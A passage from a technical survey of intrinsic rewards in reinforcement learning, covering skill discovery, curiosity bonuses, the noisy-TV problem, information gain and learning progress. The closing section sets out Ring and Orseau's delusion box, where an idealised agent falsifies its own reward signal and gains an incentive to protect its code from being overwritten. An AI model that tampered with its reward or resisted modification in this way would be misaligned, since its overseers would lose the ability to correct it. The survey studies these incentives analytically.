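5. If p is not fixed, the labels that earned a high reward become more likely.

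In the first test, an agent with 30 equally likely skill labels moved around a grid and was pushed in a random direction after one step in five. A confident, correct guess of the label earned a reward of about log 30, or 4.9 bits, and the skills learned to go to different places. The second grid was designed to defeat fixed action sequences. Squares alternated between those where only left and right were safe and those where only up and down were safe, and a wrong move sent the agent to a trap. Because valid moves sometimes did nothing, an agent following a fixed sequence soon lost track of which kind of square it was on. The open area therefore had little empowerment by the older measure, and longer sequences lowered it further. Skills that chose actions based on the agent's current position learned to cross the area safely.

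Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, turned this into a method for simulated robots, known as DIAYN. Its discriminator guesses from every state along the way, so the agent gets a reward at each step:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

DIAYN also keeps p, the distribution from which skills are sampled, uniform. When p is learned, skills that are already distinct are sampled more often and get most of the practice. On a simulated running robot, Variational Intrinsic Control, which learns p, soon sampled only a handful of skills. Finally, DIAYN rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. The full objective is I(S;Z) + H(A|S,Z), with the second term weighted by 0.1 in the experiments.

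The running robot learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk in many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then took the skill that scored best on each benchmark task and continued training it on the task reward. On three robots, averaged over five runs, this was faster than training from scratch, not counting the steps spent learning the skills.

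### Two bits for a room or a pixel

Falling over is as easy to recognise as running, so it earns the same reward. With four equally likely skill labels, the maximum reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits, which the agent receives when the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 1. The agent can receive this maximum whether the four skills end in different rooms or one pixel apart.

The following table compares three sets of four skills in an open square of 8×8 cells, ignoring the time it takes to get into position. The last column is a distance score, the average number of cells by which the places one skill visits would have to shift to match the places all four visit together.

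| What the four skills do | H(S) | H(S\|Z) | Mutual information | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand on four neighbouring cells | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 cell |
| Stand in the four far corners | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 7 cells |
| Wander evenly, each over its own quarter | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 4 cells |

The discriminator classifies correctly in all three rows, so better training would not help. Standing on neighbouring cells is an undesirable optimum and the easiest of the three to find.

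Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference between states is enough to tell two skills apart, and they added the action entropy for this reason. If a skill acts randomly, it drifts, and it stays recognisable only if it keeps well away from the others. They prove that in grid worlds the optimum divides the states evenly among the skills and has each skill visit its share uniformly, as in the last row. But the pressure depends on random actions blurring the difference. If the room contains a switch with four settings that the agent can set only once, each skill can choose its own setting and then act at random without ever leaving the room. (A proof from 2026 shows that even DIAYN's exact optimum can explore badly.)

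More labels would also help in a grid. With 64 labels, the agent could earn the full 6 bits only by using every cell. A continuous space, however, has infinitely many positions. In their work on the geometry of empowerment, Ji and colleagues prove that for any number of skills and any radius, however small, some continuous environment can fit that many distinct skills inside a ball of that radius.

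### Discriminators in unfamiliar places

Even where the optimum is good, agents often fail to reach it. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) traces this to the discriminator's behavior in states it has never seen. Suppose there are 128 skill labels. In a familiar state, the discriminator might give the right label a probability of 0.5, which earns the agent 6 bits of reward. In a new state, a uniform prediction earns nothing, and if the discriminator extrapolates badly and gives the right label a probability of 0.001, the agent loses about 3 bits. The agent therefore learns to avoid the new state, even though it may be ideal for telling skills apart, and the discriminator never gets the data that would correct its predictions there.

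This estimate is faulty, although it is too low rather than too high. As with the two rooms in the previous section, the agent stays where its discriminator is already good.

The difficulty is that a low score can have two causes. Several skills may really visit the same state, or the discriminator may lack data. Strouse and colleagues separate the two by training several discriminators and paying the agent for their disagreement:

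bonus = H(average of the guesses) − average of H(each guess).

Suppose there are two discriminators and two skills. If both discriminators assign each skill a probability of 0.5, their average prediction has 1 bit of entropy and so does each individual prediction. The bonus is the difference, which is zero. If one discriminator assigns the skills 0.9 and 0.1 and the other assigns them 0.1 and 0.9, the average prediction still has 1 bit of entropy, but each individual prediction has only 0.47, so the agent earns 0.53 bits. This bonus, called DISDAIN, estimates how much the discriminators would learn from the visit, and it shrinks as they come to agree.

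The first test was a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. The agent started in a corner and had 20 steps, enough to reach 103 of the cells, and it had 128 labels, so it could learn at most 103 skills. The effective number of skills was calculated as 2 to the power of the average reward in bits. Without a bonus, agents never got past 30 skills and barely left the first room. Since there were more labels than cells, the best policy for the mutual information would have used all four rooms, so the objective itself did not keep them there. With DISDAIN, agents learned about three times as many skills, and the best runs reached about 90. The skills were also better at reaching cells that the experimenters chose as goals. A simple bonus for rarely visited cells did about as well as DISDAIN. The plotted averages cover only the ten best of 20 runs for each method.

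Counting visits is impractical when the states are images. On 57 Atari games with 64 labels, DISDAIN increased the number of skills overall, but random network distillation, a popular novelty bonus, did not. The best weight for the distillation bonus was close to zero, because the bonus harmed skill learning once it was comparable in size to the skill reward.

*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) objects that the first skills to reach a new region use up the disagreement that DISDAIN rewards, so skills that arrive later get no bonus there. If all the skills have settled in an easy corner, the bonus there is also gone.

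Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, blame the logarithm. Let P be the probability that a perfect discriminator would give the right label, and let the real one give P + δ, where the error δ averages zero. The error in the logarithmic reward then averages about −E[δ²]/(2P²), and its variance is at least roughly Var(δ)/P². If δ has a standard deviation of 0.02, the reward has a spread of about 0.04 nats when P is 0.5, but about 0.4 nats when P is 0.05. Early in training with 128 labels, most values of P are smaller still. They therefore replace the reward with

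r = max(q(z|s) − p(z), 0),

which doesn't magnify small errors.

In the same four rooms, over three runs, this reward nearly matched DISDAIN with a single discriminator and easily beat a clipped version of the logarithmic reward. The clipping at zero alone was worth about 23 skills. That is surprisingly large for a change that never alters the reward by more than 1/128, and three runs are few. For evidence that noise is the cause, Li and colleagues turned to another task, in which an agent moves a small window over a cluttered image to recognise a digit. When they supplied a discriminator from a finished training run, the logarithmic, linear and simple right-or-wrong rewards all performed similarly. When the discriminator had to learn alongside the agent, the clipped linear reward lost the least. (They call supplying the finished discriminator "reward hacking", which is unrelated to the usual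 meaning.)

Their assumption that errors average zero also comes from the digit task, where it held except at the very start. It can't hold in a new cell that only one skill visits, because the correct probability there is 1 and any error is an underestimate. The linear reward is also too low in such a cell, but it can't fall below zero, whereas the unclipped logarithm has no lower bound.

The second version of Variational Intrinsic Control, which drops the preset labels so that the number of skills has no fixed limit, has a different estimation problem. According to *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020), its reward is biased when the environment is random, and training converges to skills that convey less than the maximum amount of information.

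### Paying for coverage or distance

Better estimates do not change the table above. Under the linear reward, four perfectly recognisable skills earn 0.75 each whether they take the agent to places a pixel apart or to different corners, and DISDAIN's bonus falls to zero once the discriminators agree. The designer has to change what the agent maximises to make it prefer one row to another.

*COLLIE* (2026) notes that mutual information doesn't encourage exploration and may lead to static behaviour, and lists several remedies. One is to explore first by some other method and learn the skills from the trajectories it collects. This doesn't change the objective, but it gives the discriminator data from places the skills would not have visited. Another is to add the entropy of the visited states to the reward, which favours the last row of the table, where H(S) is 6 bits instead of 2. However,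 watching a noisy television also raises this entropy.

The mutual information can also be written as H(S) − H(S|Z) instead of H(Z) − H(Z|S). *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses this form because it makes the state entropy an explicit term that the agent can raise. The two forms are equal when computed exactly. In the table, the third set of skills gains 4 bits of state entropy, but H(S|Z) also rises by 4 bits, so the mutual information is unchanged. Any advantage in exploration must therefore come from how the method estimates or weights the terms.

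*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes distance-based methods as replacing mutual information with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The last column of the table is a score of this kind, and the far corners outscore the neighbouring cells by 7 to 1. In training, a scoring function replaces the discriminator, and its output can change by at most one unit for each unit of distance. A small movement can therefore earn only a small reward, however recognisable it is.

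The skills an agent learns by maximising distance depend on how one measures distance. If distance is the difference between camera images, a flickering light may count for more than a walk across the room. *METRA* (2023) instead measures distance by the number of time steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This removes the incentive to twitch in place, but the agent still seeks distant states whether or not they are useful to anyone.

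*Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) replies that mutual information skill learning (MISL) suffices if it is implemented well. But *COLLIE* describes its remedy as removing an "anti-exploration" term from the mutual information. An agent trained without that term no longer maximises mutual information, so the reply defends this family of methods better than it defends the objective itself.

### Which tasks the skills prepare for

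Skills are learned in advance in the hope that they will help with tasks nobody has specified yet. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) worked out when they do, assuming finitely many states and an algorithm that maximises its objective exactly. They describe a policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each state. The achievable shares form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. If reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its shares. Each such reward therefore has an optimal policy at some corner of the polytope, and every corner is optimal for some such reward.

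The skills that maximise mutual information all lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some task. This guarantee is weak, because the task might be as trivial as lying on the floor. The skills also miss most corners. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, barring coincidences in the geometry, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, however many labels the designer provides. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With five actions and 104 states, there are at most 104 distinct skills but up to about 5 × 10⁷² corners. In one of their examples, with three states, the optimum has only two skills. An agent that just picks its best skill for a new task will often do badly.

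They prove something more favourable about the skills' average. Suppose an adversary picks the reward after the agent has chosen a starting distribution ρ over states. The agent then moves to a new distribution ρ*, and its loss is

regret(ρ*) + KL(ρ*‖ρ),

where the regret is how far ρ* falls short of the best achievable reward and the divergence is the price of moving. The starting point with the smallest worst-case loss is the average state distribution of the skills, which the agent gets by drawing a skill at random and following it. That smallest loss equals the maximum mutual information. However, the theorem assumes a learner that can move directly from one state distribution to another, without having to discover which actions produce it. Eysenbach and colleagues call this idealised and somewhat unrealistic.

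For discrete states, Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average task, not the worst one, when the agent can choose only among skills it already has. They draw each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution such as the uniform one. The best skill's average reward is then at least about half the mutual information in nats. For four skills that each occupy one of four states, the guaranteed average is 0.69 and the actual average is about 2.06.

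When neighbouring cells have independent rewards, moving one cell is as useful as moving to another room, so it is appropriate that mutual information treats the two moves alike. In most tasks, though, nearby cells have related rewards. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, skills that stay inside a ball of radius ε differ in average reward by at most 2Lε, however many bits they convey. The guarantee is also only a lower bound, so it can't be used to rank starting states. In one example, an agent can reach two destinations reliably from one state or three less reliably from another. The first state has more mutual information, but the second gives better results on random rewards. When tasks depend more on some states than on others, a state can have arbitrarily high mutual information and still offer almost no ability to adapt.

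Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore specify which differences between skills matter. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) first trains an encoder on recorded reference motions, then trains imitation and skill discovery simultaneously. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* uses human judgements.

The choice arises again when the behaviour is text. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the mutual-information objective to language models that train on problems with checkable answers, and connects it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Different labels are meant to produce different lines of reasoning, so that repeated attempts don't all fail in the same way. But a model could also make its labels perfectly recognisable by starting its answers with a different word for each label. With four labels, this would earn the same 2 bits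 as four different proofs.

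## Rewards for surprise, novelty and learning

Curiosity rewards depend on what an agent doesn't yet know, whereas empowerment and skill discovery reward it for what it can bring about. Researchers have tried rewarding prediction error, novel states, information gain and learning progress. All four rewards are high in an unfamiliar room, but they differ when part of the environment is random.

### Two coins

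Suppose an agent can toss a coin that it knows to be fair. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to each side, so every toss gives it −log₂ ½ = 1 bit of surprise, but it learns nothing from any of them.

Now suppose the coin's probability of heads, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent starts with a uniform belief about it. The first toss again brings 1 bit of surprise. But if it lands heads, the agent's belief changes from a flat density of 1 to a density of 2θ. The information gain is the KL divergence of the new belief from the old one:

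∫ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 0.28 bits, with θ running from 0 to 1.

Tails gives the same amount. Later tosses teach the agent less, as these averages show:

| Coin of unknown bias | 1st toss | 2nd toss | 11th toss | 101st toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 bit | 0.92 bits | 0.78 bits | 0.73 bits |
| Information gain | 0.28 bits | 0.20 bits | 0.056 bits | 0.007 bits |

In every column, surprise exceeds information gain by 0.72 bits, the entropy of a toss averaged over all possible biases. Over the first 100 tosses, the agent collects about 75 bits of surprise, of which only 2.7 are information about the coin.

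The same split holds in general. If outcomes follow a distribution p and the agent predicts q, its average surprise is

E[−log q] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term is noise in the world. The second is the error in the agent's model, and only this error can shrink with learning. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) shows that when the agent is unsure which p is true, the average of the second term over its beliefs is the expected information gain.

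An agent that seeks high H(p) has found a wrong optimum, because the outcomes really are surprising. The second term can also stay high, for instance when the model is too small to learn a real pattern. In that case, prediction error is a faulty estimate of how much the agent could still learn.

### Prediction error and the choice of features

The simplest curiosity reward is the surprise itself. The agent trains a forward model to predict the next observation from the current one and its own action, and earns

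r = −log p(φ(x′)|x,a),

where x′ is the next observation and φ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers called features. If the predictions are Gaussian with a fixed variance, maximising this reward amounts to maximising the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.

The choice of φ determines which surprises count. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so a reward for errors in the pixels would keep it there, although the leaves make no difference to it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module therefore trains the features on another problem. A network looks at the features of two consecutive states, s and s′, and guesses which action the agent took in between. (Mohamed and Rezende's decoder does the same job when K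 = 1.) The leaves don't help with this guess, so the network has no reason to represent them. A forward model then predicts the features of the next state, φ̂(s′), and the reward is

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where η sets the scale. Pathak and colleagues expected the agent to earn nothing from noise that it neither controls nor is affected by. However, the features may also omit things that matter but that the agent can't immediately affect, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out.

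Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor the signal that a game had ended. That signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive will score well. The curious agent outscored a random one in 75% of the Atari games when it used features from the action-guessing network, and in 70% when it used features from an untrained random network. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained with a very large batch size discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down.

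These scores show how closely curiosity matches the task in games. In Breakout, every brick the ball removes makes the pattern harder to predict, and losing the last life brings back a wall of bricks that the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore has a reason to hit bricks and stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. In games where exploration had little to do with the score, the curious agent sometimes did worse than a random one.

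### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues then tested the effect of a noisy television in a nine-room 3D maze, where an agent starts in the first room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the furthest room. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the experimenters added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features. Given enough time, in some runs the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently.

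The remote control undermines Pathak and colleagues' defence because the agent now causes the noise. To infer from two images that the agent pressed the button, the network has to represent what is on the screen, and the forward model then has to predict the next picture.

Even a perfect forward model would not solve this problem. If the television has 32 equally likely channels, the agent can't predict which one will come next, so each press brings 5 bits of surprise. With γ = 0.99, pressing the button forever gives a return of 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 bits, far more than the agent would get from a room that takes 50 bits to learn. The television only delayed the runs that eventually reached the goal, but for an agent rewarded only for surprise, the optimal policy is still to keep pressing the button, which is not the intended behavior.

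Burda and colleagues did not see this effect in their games. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues later spotted it in videos of a curious agent playing Bank Heist, a game in which the player drives through mazes robbing banks (*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, 2022). Whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. The agent had learned to keep driving in and out while dropping dynamite, and it could not predict the explosions or where the banks would appear.

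### Counting visits and imitating a random network

A designer can also reward the agent for reaching states it has seldom seen, without using predictions about what happens next. If there are few states, the agent counts its visits n(s) to each and receives a reward of 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s). The reward for watching a television with 32 channels soon shrinks as each channel becomes familiar, but white noise stays rewarding because the picture never repeats. Even without a television, almost every image in a 3D maze is new, so exact counts are of little use for identifying unexplored places.

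Pseudo-counts, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016, use a model that assigns a probability to every image. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it and ρ′ the probability after it has trained on it once. If the model were a simple counter, with N sightings of this image out of n, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

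If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the image counts as having appeared about twice, even if the agent has seen only similar images. An agent with this bonus explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a record at the time.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a simpler substitute for counting. They take a neural network f with random weights, which they never train, and train a second network f̂ to reproduce its output on the images the agent sees. The reward is the remaining error,

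r = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖²,

which tends to be low for images like those in the training data and high for unfamiliar ones. The correct answer for each image is fixed, so a coin toss adds nothing to the error once both faces are familiar. In principle, f̂ could learn to copy f on every possible image, and the bonus would then vanish even in rooms the agent had never entered. That would be a faulty estimate of novelty. A test with handwritten digits suggested that ordinary training doesn't generalise this far, because the error on a rare digit fell only as the network saw more examples of it.

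They compared this bonus with forward prediction in Montezuma's Revenge, keeping the rest of the system the same. To make the game less deterministic, they used "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. The agent with random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and only 400 for one with a forward-prediction bonus. The forward-prediction agent pursued its bonus at the expense of the task, moving back and forth between two rooms because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step would cross the boundary.

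The agent with random network distillation developed a different habit, which Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often stayed near things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in the game Pitfall!, and they tentatively explain it by the fact that dangerous positions are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. If that is right, the bonus measured novelty correctly, but the agent had found an optimum its designers did not intend. The reward does not distinguish states that are rare because they are far away from states that are rare because agents tend to die there.

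The same bonus also rewards opening the nearest door. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the exit is behind two locked doors. To finish the level, an agent must leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them brings an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues' agent rarely found this strategy, though one run visited all 24 rooms and passed the level once.

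### Information gain

An agent that earned information gain would ignore the fair coin and lose interest in the unknown one. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, made this practical for neural networks. Their forward model is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution q over the values of its weights w. After each transition the agent updates this distribution and earns the distance it moved:

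r = KL(q_new(w) ‖ q_old(w)).

For the coin of unknown bias, this is the change from a flat density to 2θ. VIME stands for "variational information maximizing exploration". "Variational" means that q is a tractable approximation to the exact posterior, which is infeasible to compute for all but very small networks. q is usually a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) uses the same simplification and notes that the agent can then approximate the divergence with a single optimisation step.

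In continuous control tasks, VIME did significantly better than heuristic exploration methods, but its performance depends on the quality of its approximation q. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports that replacing the independent Gaussian with a better approximation made exploration considerably more efficient on all three tasks tested, with the same policy-search algorithm throughout.

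The approximation also lacks the one-sided guarantee of the Barber–Agakov bound, because the divergence between two approximate posteriors can be larger or smaller than the true information gain. An agent could keep receiving reward for changes in q that bring it no closer to the truth, and that reward would come from an error in the estimate.

Caron and colleagues proved that the exact information gain from a transition converges to zero as the number of observations grows, so a noisy television can't hold an agent rewarded this way forever. They assume that the next state is a fixed function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise, and that the agent's prior doesn't rule out the true dynamics. Under the same assumptions, the value of a policy under the task reward plus the bonus converges to its value under the task reward alone.

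The theorem describes the end of training, however, and the end may be a long way off. For one standard type of model, and a true function with smoothness α, they show that the bonus falls at a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/α)),

where d is the number of dimensions of the state and action together. If α is 2 and there are two dimensions, the exponent is −1/3, so cutting the bonus to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data. With 20 dimensions it takes a trillion times as much. This is a worst-case rate for data collected passively, and Caron and colleagues note that an agent that chooses its data may do better. The proofs also concern the exact posterior, not VIME's approximation. (Idealised agents that seek knowledge with an exact posterior come up in the next section, and bonuses that preserve the best policy without waiting for this limit come later.)

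### Ensembles and predicted noise

Most of the remedies for the noisy television that take less computation try to separate the agent's ignorance from noise without keeping a full posterior. One is to train several forward models from different starting points and reward the agent for the variance between their predictions. After enough tosses of a fair coin, all of them predict heads half the time, and the variance disappears. If the models output probability distributions, the agent can use the DISDAIN formula from the previous section, with predictions of the next state in place of guesses about the skill label. Caron and colleagues show that the result approximates the expected information gain. The agent can compute this approximation before it acts, whereas VIME's reward requires the next state. In their curve-fitting test, where some regions were noisier than others, the entropy of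 the average prediction was highest in the noisiest region, but the expected information gain stayed low there because the models already had plenty of data.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep a single forward model and add a second output, which predicts how noisy the next state will be. The agent earns

r = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − c·(total predicted variance),

where μ̂ is the predicted next state and c is a weight. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25 on every toss and so is the variance, so with c = 1 the agent earns nothing. The network learns both outputs by minimising, for each element of the state,

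(squared error)/(predicted variance) + b·log(predicted variance).

The first term discourages it from predicting too little noise and the second from predicting too much.

The method, an agent that predicts noise, was tested in grid worlds with four or six rooms, where choosing the "done" action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error lost most of its exploration, and random network distillation also did badly. The noise-predicting agent and an ensemble were almost unaffected. In versions of Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders with an extra action that showed a random photograph in place of the game, the ensemble, random network distillation and curiosity with the action-guessing features all failed. Only the noise-predicting agent kept making progress, although without the extra action it did less well than either random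 network distillation or curiosity.

Random network distillation correctly treats every photograph as new, so its failure here is a wrong optimum. The ensemble's failure looks like a faulty estimate. Its models disagree because each has seen too few photographs to settle on their average, which is all the agent could learn about what comes next. Mavor-Parker and colleagues likewise suspect that the approximation breaks down when the trap contains many new states. The ensemble did considerably worse still when they replaced the photographs with random pixels.

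Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own method depends on settings that the designer has to choose. In the grid world with b = 0.1, the agent found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it, whereas with b = 1 it found 85 and 5. This is partly because, for a given squared error, the loss is smallest when the predicted variance is the error divided by b, so b = 0.1 makes the network predict about ten times the real noise. Once the predictions settle, the reward is negative almost everywhere, and in this experiment they clipped negative rewards to zero. Presumably the agent explored because it still received rewards for transitions whose variance the network had not yet learned to exaggerate. In the video games they used b = 1 and c = 2. A fair coin then gives a reward of −0.25 per toss, so the agent avoids noise instead of merely ignoring it.

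The variance output is also least reliable in unfamiliar places, as they acknowledge. If it predicts heavy noise in a room the agent has never seen, the agent stays out, so the prediction goes uncorrected. The discriminators in the previous section have the same problem.

In Bank Heist, the method got agents out of the trap at the maze entrance. Four of the five runs explored well or extremely well, and the fifth stopped exploring. Some agents learned that the police don't chase a driver who robs no banks, and they explored the maze undisturbed in extremely long games, although players are meant to rob banks.

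### Learning progress

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions rather than for prediction error. Noise then cancels out because it adds equally to the error before and after learning. Pathak and colleagues considered the idea in 2017 but knew of no computationally feasible way to measure the improvement.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measure it with two networks. The first is an ordinary forward model. The second, g, predicts the logarithm of the squared error that the previous version of the forward model would have made. The reward compares the two:

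r = g(o,a) − log(current squared error),

where o is the observation and a the action. If the forward model has improved on transitions like this one since its last update, the agent earns a positive reward.

In a test with handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward for both kinds of transition fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps, and until then it gave the two kinds different rewards, so an agent would have preferred the random digits for a time.

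Hou and colleagues also tested exploration in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. Agents with the learning-progress reward visited 1,434 places when one wall displayed random pixels and 1,340 when the idle action showed a random photograph, the most of any method in both cases. Hou and colleagues claim the highest coverage in every version of the maze, but their plot for the version without noise shows EDT, a method that rewards distance from earlier states, in the lead with 1,276. The difference is tiny, since the overall average for learning progress implies about 1,269 there.

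The cost of this robustness is clearer in Mountain Car, a simple task in which the state is the position and speed of a car. The noisy version has an extra action that freezes the car and returns random numbers. The table gives the percentage of 100 regions of the state space that agents visited, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
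| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error on action-guessing features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise from the television hurt learning progress the least, but without noise learning progress performed much worse than the ensemble. With noise it led the ensemble by 6 points, though its own results had a spread of 14.6 points. Subtracting predicted noise, which worked in the experiments that introduced it, did poorly here even without the television. The results of such comparisons depend a good deal on who tunes the competing methods.

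The method's theory is also weaker than it sounds. Hou and colleagues describe their reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, meaning that more information brings more reward. Their theorem shows that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and that under certain conditions one is zero exactly when the other is. A transition with less information could still earn a higher reward. The theorem also applies to an improved model scored on the data it has just fitted, whereas the algorithm scores the model on new transitions. Hou and colleagues assume Gaussian noise and admit that the analysis is difficult without it.

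Even with a perfect measure of learning progress, the behaviour that earns the most reward could be the wrong one. Neural networks tend to forget what they have stopped practising. If an agent's model forgets one room while it trains on another, the agent can go back, relearn the first room and earn the same reward again. It could alternate between the two indefinitely, improving on every visit but gaining no lasting knowledge.

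### Avoiding surprise

Reversing the sign of the first reward in this section produces an agent that looks for what it can predict. It earns log q for each observation, which on average is

−H(p) − KL(p‖q).

Each toss of a fair coin lowers this agent's reward by 1 bit, so it avoids the coin. It can raise its reward by improving its model, which shrinks the second term, but it is usually quicker to go somewhere where both terms are already close to zero. The agent of Lidayan and colleagues that sits facing a blank wall has done this. Neuroscientists who think that brains minimise surprise have faced the same objection, known as the "dark-room problem": why don't animals find a dark room and stay there?

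Estimation error is less dangerous here than for curiosity. On fresh data, a bad model can only lower the agent's average reward, because the KL divergence is never negative. The agent at the wall has found a wrong optimum, and improving the model would not make it leave.

A reward for avoiding surprise is more useful in an environment that disrupts the agent even when it does nothing. Like Mohamed and Rezende's empowered agent, an agent with this reward would have a reason to wall itself off from the lava if being caught moved it somewhere unpredictable. But its behavior depends on what happens after it dies. The curious agents of Burda and colleagues avoided dying because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. An agent that avoids surprise may instead earn the most reward by dying as soon as the game becomes difficult, because that returns it to the familiar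 start.

If the return stops at death, the agent does even better by dying. For discrete outcomes log q is never positive, so no further step can raise the total. Burda and colleagues observe that an agent with negative rewards tries to end the episode as quickly as possible. The designer can prevent this by adding a constant, say 2 bits per step, so that surviving increases the return wherever the average surprise is below 2 bits. The agent's incentive to stay alive then comes from the constant, which the designer has to choose with the task in mind.

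## What a perfect maximiser of an intrinsic reward would do

Every agent described so far learns from limited experience, which makes it hard to tell a bad reward from bad learning. Theorists avoid this problem by giving the agent unlimited computing power. Their usual model is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It discards the programs that its experience contradicts, then takes the action with the highest expected reward according to the remaining programs. No computer could run AIXI, but if an agent like this does something useless, the cause is what it maximises.

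### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine that such an agent can rewrite its own observations. One part of each action affects the world, and the other part is a program. A device called the delusion box runs this program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent sees only the output. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box to deceive themselves.

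The reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of its observation, so it can make the box show a 1 at every step. It can't be sure that the box exists. If it gives this a probability of P, using the box earns at least P per step on average. Without the box it earns at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), where r̄ is the reward it expects to earn honestly. Using the box is therefore better once

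P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an honest 0.5 per step will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure.

The goal-seeking agent earns a single reward when its observations match a goal, and the reward halves with each step of delay. Suppose the box can display a matching sequence of observations in 3 steps, while producing one without the box takes 10. Using the box is then worth at least P/8 and working without it at most 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box if P is above 1/128.

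The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. An ideal predictor makes roughly n mistakes while learning a world with a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It makes fewer mistakes learning that there is a box than learning the whole world, because many programs contain a box and their weights add up. Once the agent believes the box exists, it programs the box to show something predictable forever, which has the same effect as facing a blank wall.

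The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some future date. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the worlds that fit its history h. Suppose eight equally likely worlds all contain a delusion box and differ in three yes-or-no facts. If the agent looks up all three facts, ρ(h) falls from 1 to 1/8. If it uses the box, it sees only observations it wrote itself, which fit all eight worlds equally well, so ρ(h) stays at 1. The agent therefore has a reason to look at the real world.

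Ring and Orseau then let the world overwrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent that has set its box to show 1 forever can lose reward only by being overwritten. In a simple case where an overwritten agent earns nothing, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. It can still watch for threats, because it has to falsify only the reward. The prediction-seeking agent has to falsify everything it sees, so it must either accept prediction errors or stay blind to danger. The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to survive, since it can learn nothing once overwritten, but survival alone earns it nothing.

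### What the arguments assume

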